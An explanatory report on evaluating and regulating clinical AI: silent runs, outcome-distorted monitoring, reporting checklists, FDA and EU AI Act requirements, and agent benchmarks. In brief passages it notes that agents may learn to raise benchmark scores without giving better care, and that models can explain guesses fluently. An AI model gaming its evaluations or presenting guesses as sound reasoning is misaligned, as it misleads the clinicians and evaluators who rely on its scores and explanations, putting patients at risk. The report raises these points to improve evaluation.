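In a silent run, the model makes predictions on live data and nobody acts on them. This can expose a broken data feed within days, but measuring accuracy takes much longer. Suppose a unit treats 1,000 patients a year, 50 of them die, and the model's true sensitivity is 80%. By chance alone, the sensitivity measured after a year could easily be from 69% to 91%. The hospital could tell that the model had some value, but not whether it was slightly better or worse than the old one.

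A silent run also cannot show how staff will respond to an alarm. They may ignore it, or trust it when it is wrong. Only a trial with users can show this, and the trial needs a comparison group because patients and staff also change for other reasons.

Monitoring is hard because a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 100 patients set off an alarm and 34 of them would have died without it. If the alarms lead to treatment that saves ten, the records show 24 deaths, and the model seems to have become less accurate. A hospital that recalibrated the model on those records would lower the predicted risk for patients like those the alarms had helped. To avoid this, the hospital has to record what staff did after each alarm.

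*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends watching for near misses, failures to call for help and outdated advice that the system keeps repeating. It also argues that a system that improves the process of care should not be considered a failure just because patients don't benefit in the short term. That is reasonable for rare outcomes, because even a trial with thousands of patients can miss an effect on them. But the same argument could also excuse a tool that only produces better notes.

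### What authors have to report

Two checklists cover most studies that use these datasets. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published the *TRIPOD+AI statement* for models that predict an illness or outcome. It has 27 items, applies to simple regression as well as machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version. Under this checklist, authors should report where and when the data were collected, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. They should also report how the test data differed from the training data and whether others can get the code.

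Many problems with MIMIC-III studies would be easier to spot if authors followed the checklist. The 2017 attempt to rebuild published patient groups often failed because papers did not fully describe which patients the studies included. A separate checklist covers abstracts, which is useful because many people read only the abstract.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and the model's task. Authors should report the exact version of the model, its prompts and settings, and the dates of the oldest and newest text used in training and in testing. These dates matter for MedQA because its questions were online by 2020, so the training data of a model trained on later text may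 include them.

A complete checklist makes a study easier to judge but doesn't guarantee that the study is good. For example, a team could report every item and still have tested its model on patients from a single hospital.

### What the FDA recommends

The main American document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and marked it "Not for Implementation". Its recommendations are not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

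MedTech Dive reports that, under the draft, a manufacturer should validate a device on data that sufficiently represent its intended patients, and describe how it collected each dataset and what the dataset's limitations are. The legal article *AI may make your device more efficient*, on Mondaq, adds that the validation data should come from different sites than the training data. Manufacturers should also decide in advance how they will compare results by sex, age, race, clinical site and equipment, among other things.

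A model trained on MIMIC-III would not meet the recommendation on sites if the manufacturer tested it only on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. The manufacturer could still train on MIMIC-III if it validated the model elsewhere.

Some AI features do not go through FDA review. In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first, according to MedTech Dive.

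The FDA asked for advice on regulating generative AI devices, including those built on LLMs, in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no requirements for evidence, and comments closed on 19 October. It raises the possibility of assessing a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*, this would mean benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

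An exam like MedQA could be part of the first stage. But an exam has less construct validity for a model than for a doctor, so the clinical stage would have to provide more of the evidence. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the paper cites two studies that also propose supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reporting.

### What the EU will require

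The EU's AI Act, which is a law, is more specific about place. Article 10, as published by the European Commission, requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical and functional setting where the system will be used.

A company that wanted to sell a model trained on MIMIC-III to a hospital in Dresden would therefore have to deal with differences between that hospital and the one where the data were collected, such as how often staff measure lactate. The article allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard, so MIMIC-III could be one of several.

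Developers must also test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand, state its accuracy in the instructions, and monitor it once it is on the market. These duties are in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Manufacturers can also keep selling a type of device that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, unless they change its design significantly.

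Existing device law applies in the meantime. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that most AI medical devices will count as high-risk and have to satisfy both device law and the AI Act. This could still change, because the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework, with only a limited role for the AI Act. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision of device law in December.

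### Scoring more than the final answer

Each MedQA question includes all the facts and has one accepted answer. That format does not suit an AI agent, a system that decides for itself what to ask, which tests to order and what to do next. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (*PLOS Medicine*, 2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues propose scoring the whole sequence of decisions on three points.

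| What to score | Examples of failure |
|---|---|
| Whether each action was appropriate at that moment | Ordering steps in the wrong sequence |
| Safety of the process | An invasive test without good reason; a treatment recommended without checking whether the patient can safely have it |
| Use of resources | Unnecessary tests, referrals or costs |

Suppose two agents diagnose appendicitis. One asks about the pain, requests an abdominal examination and blood tests, and then orders a scan. The other orders every available scan at once and never requests an examination. A benchmark that checks only the diagnosis would give them the same score. One of the models that Hager and colleagues tested often skipped the physical examination.

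Doctors can treat the same patient safely in different ways, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks to define a range of acceptable practice. Expert panels, guidelines, simulated patients and records of real care would help set the limits. But a benchmark that relied heavily on MIMIC records could reward agents for copying the practices of one Boston hospital.

*Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* also argues for judging the reasoning that a system shows to the doctor. This is riskier than judging its actions, because a model can explain a guess fluently, as the Glianorex experiment showed, while a log of the tests an agent ordered is harder to fake.

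The *PLOS Medicine* article proposes such benchmarks but says they are likely to be expensive and technically difficult to build. It also warns that agents may learn to raise their scores without giving better care.

### When the model changes every few months

A full trial can take longer than the useful life of the model it tests. The Kenyan trial, for example, was published in 2026 but tested a 2024 model. Developers can fairly say that such results are already out of date when they are published.

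However, the slow part is mainly the trial with users. If the original team has published its test code, another team can repeat the leakage check and the external validation on a new model within days. A hospital that saved its live data exactly as they arrived can also replay most of the silent run. MIMIC's restrictions cover the records, so a team can still publish code that contains no patient data. Even so, few of the studies that Johnson and colleagues tried to rebuild had public code.

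Reusable test environments help in the same way. With MedAgentBench, described in Stanford HAI's *Stanford develops real-world benchmarks for healthcare AI agents*, researchers can give any new agent the same tasks. If a benchmark's cases are public, later models may train on them, so a hospital would do better to share its code and keep a set of its own cases private.

Repeating the tests matters because a newer model is not always better, as the Vals AI ranking showed.

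Predetermined change control plans give regulators a partial answer. Xtalks' *What the FDA's draft guidance for AI-enabled medical devices means* notes that the FDA has final guidance on these plans. The manufacturer describes future updates in advance and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan. A plan might require each new version to match the old one on stored cases and then run silently beside it for a month. It is less clear whether replacing the LLM could count as a planned update.

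The FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies collect data from real use without the usual authorisation before sale, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot will produce evidence sooner, but without a comparison group that evidence cannot show whether patients would have improved anyway.

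An old trial can still show how people use a model. In the British trial, participants left out symptoms and often failed to pick the right illness from the model's suggestions. The same kinds of people will use the next model, so its developers know to test for these problems first, although the size of the effect may differ.

A hospital can also keep using the version it tested, but it would not get improvements, and the owner of a commercial LLM may withdraw the old version. A model that runs on the hospital's own computers avoids the risk of withdrawal.
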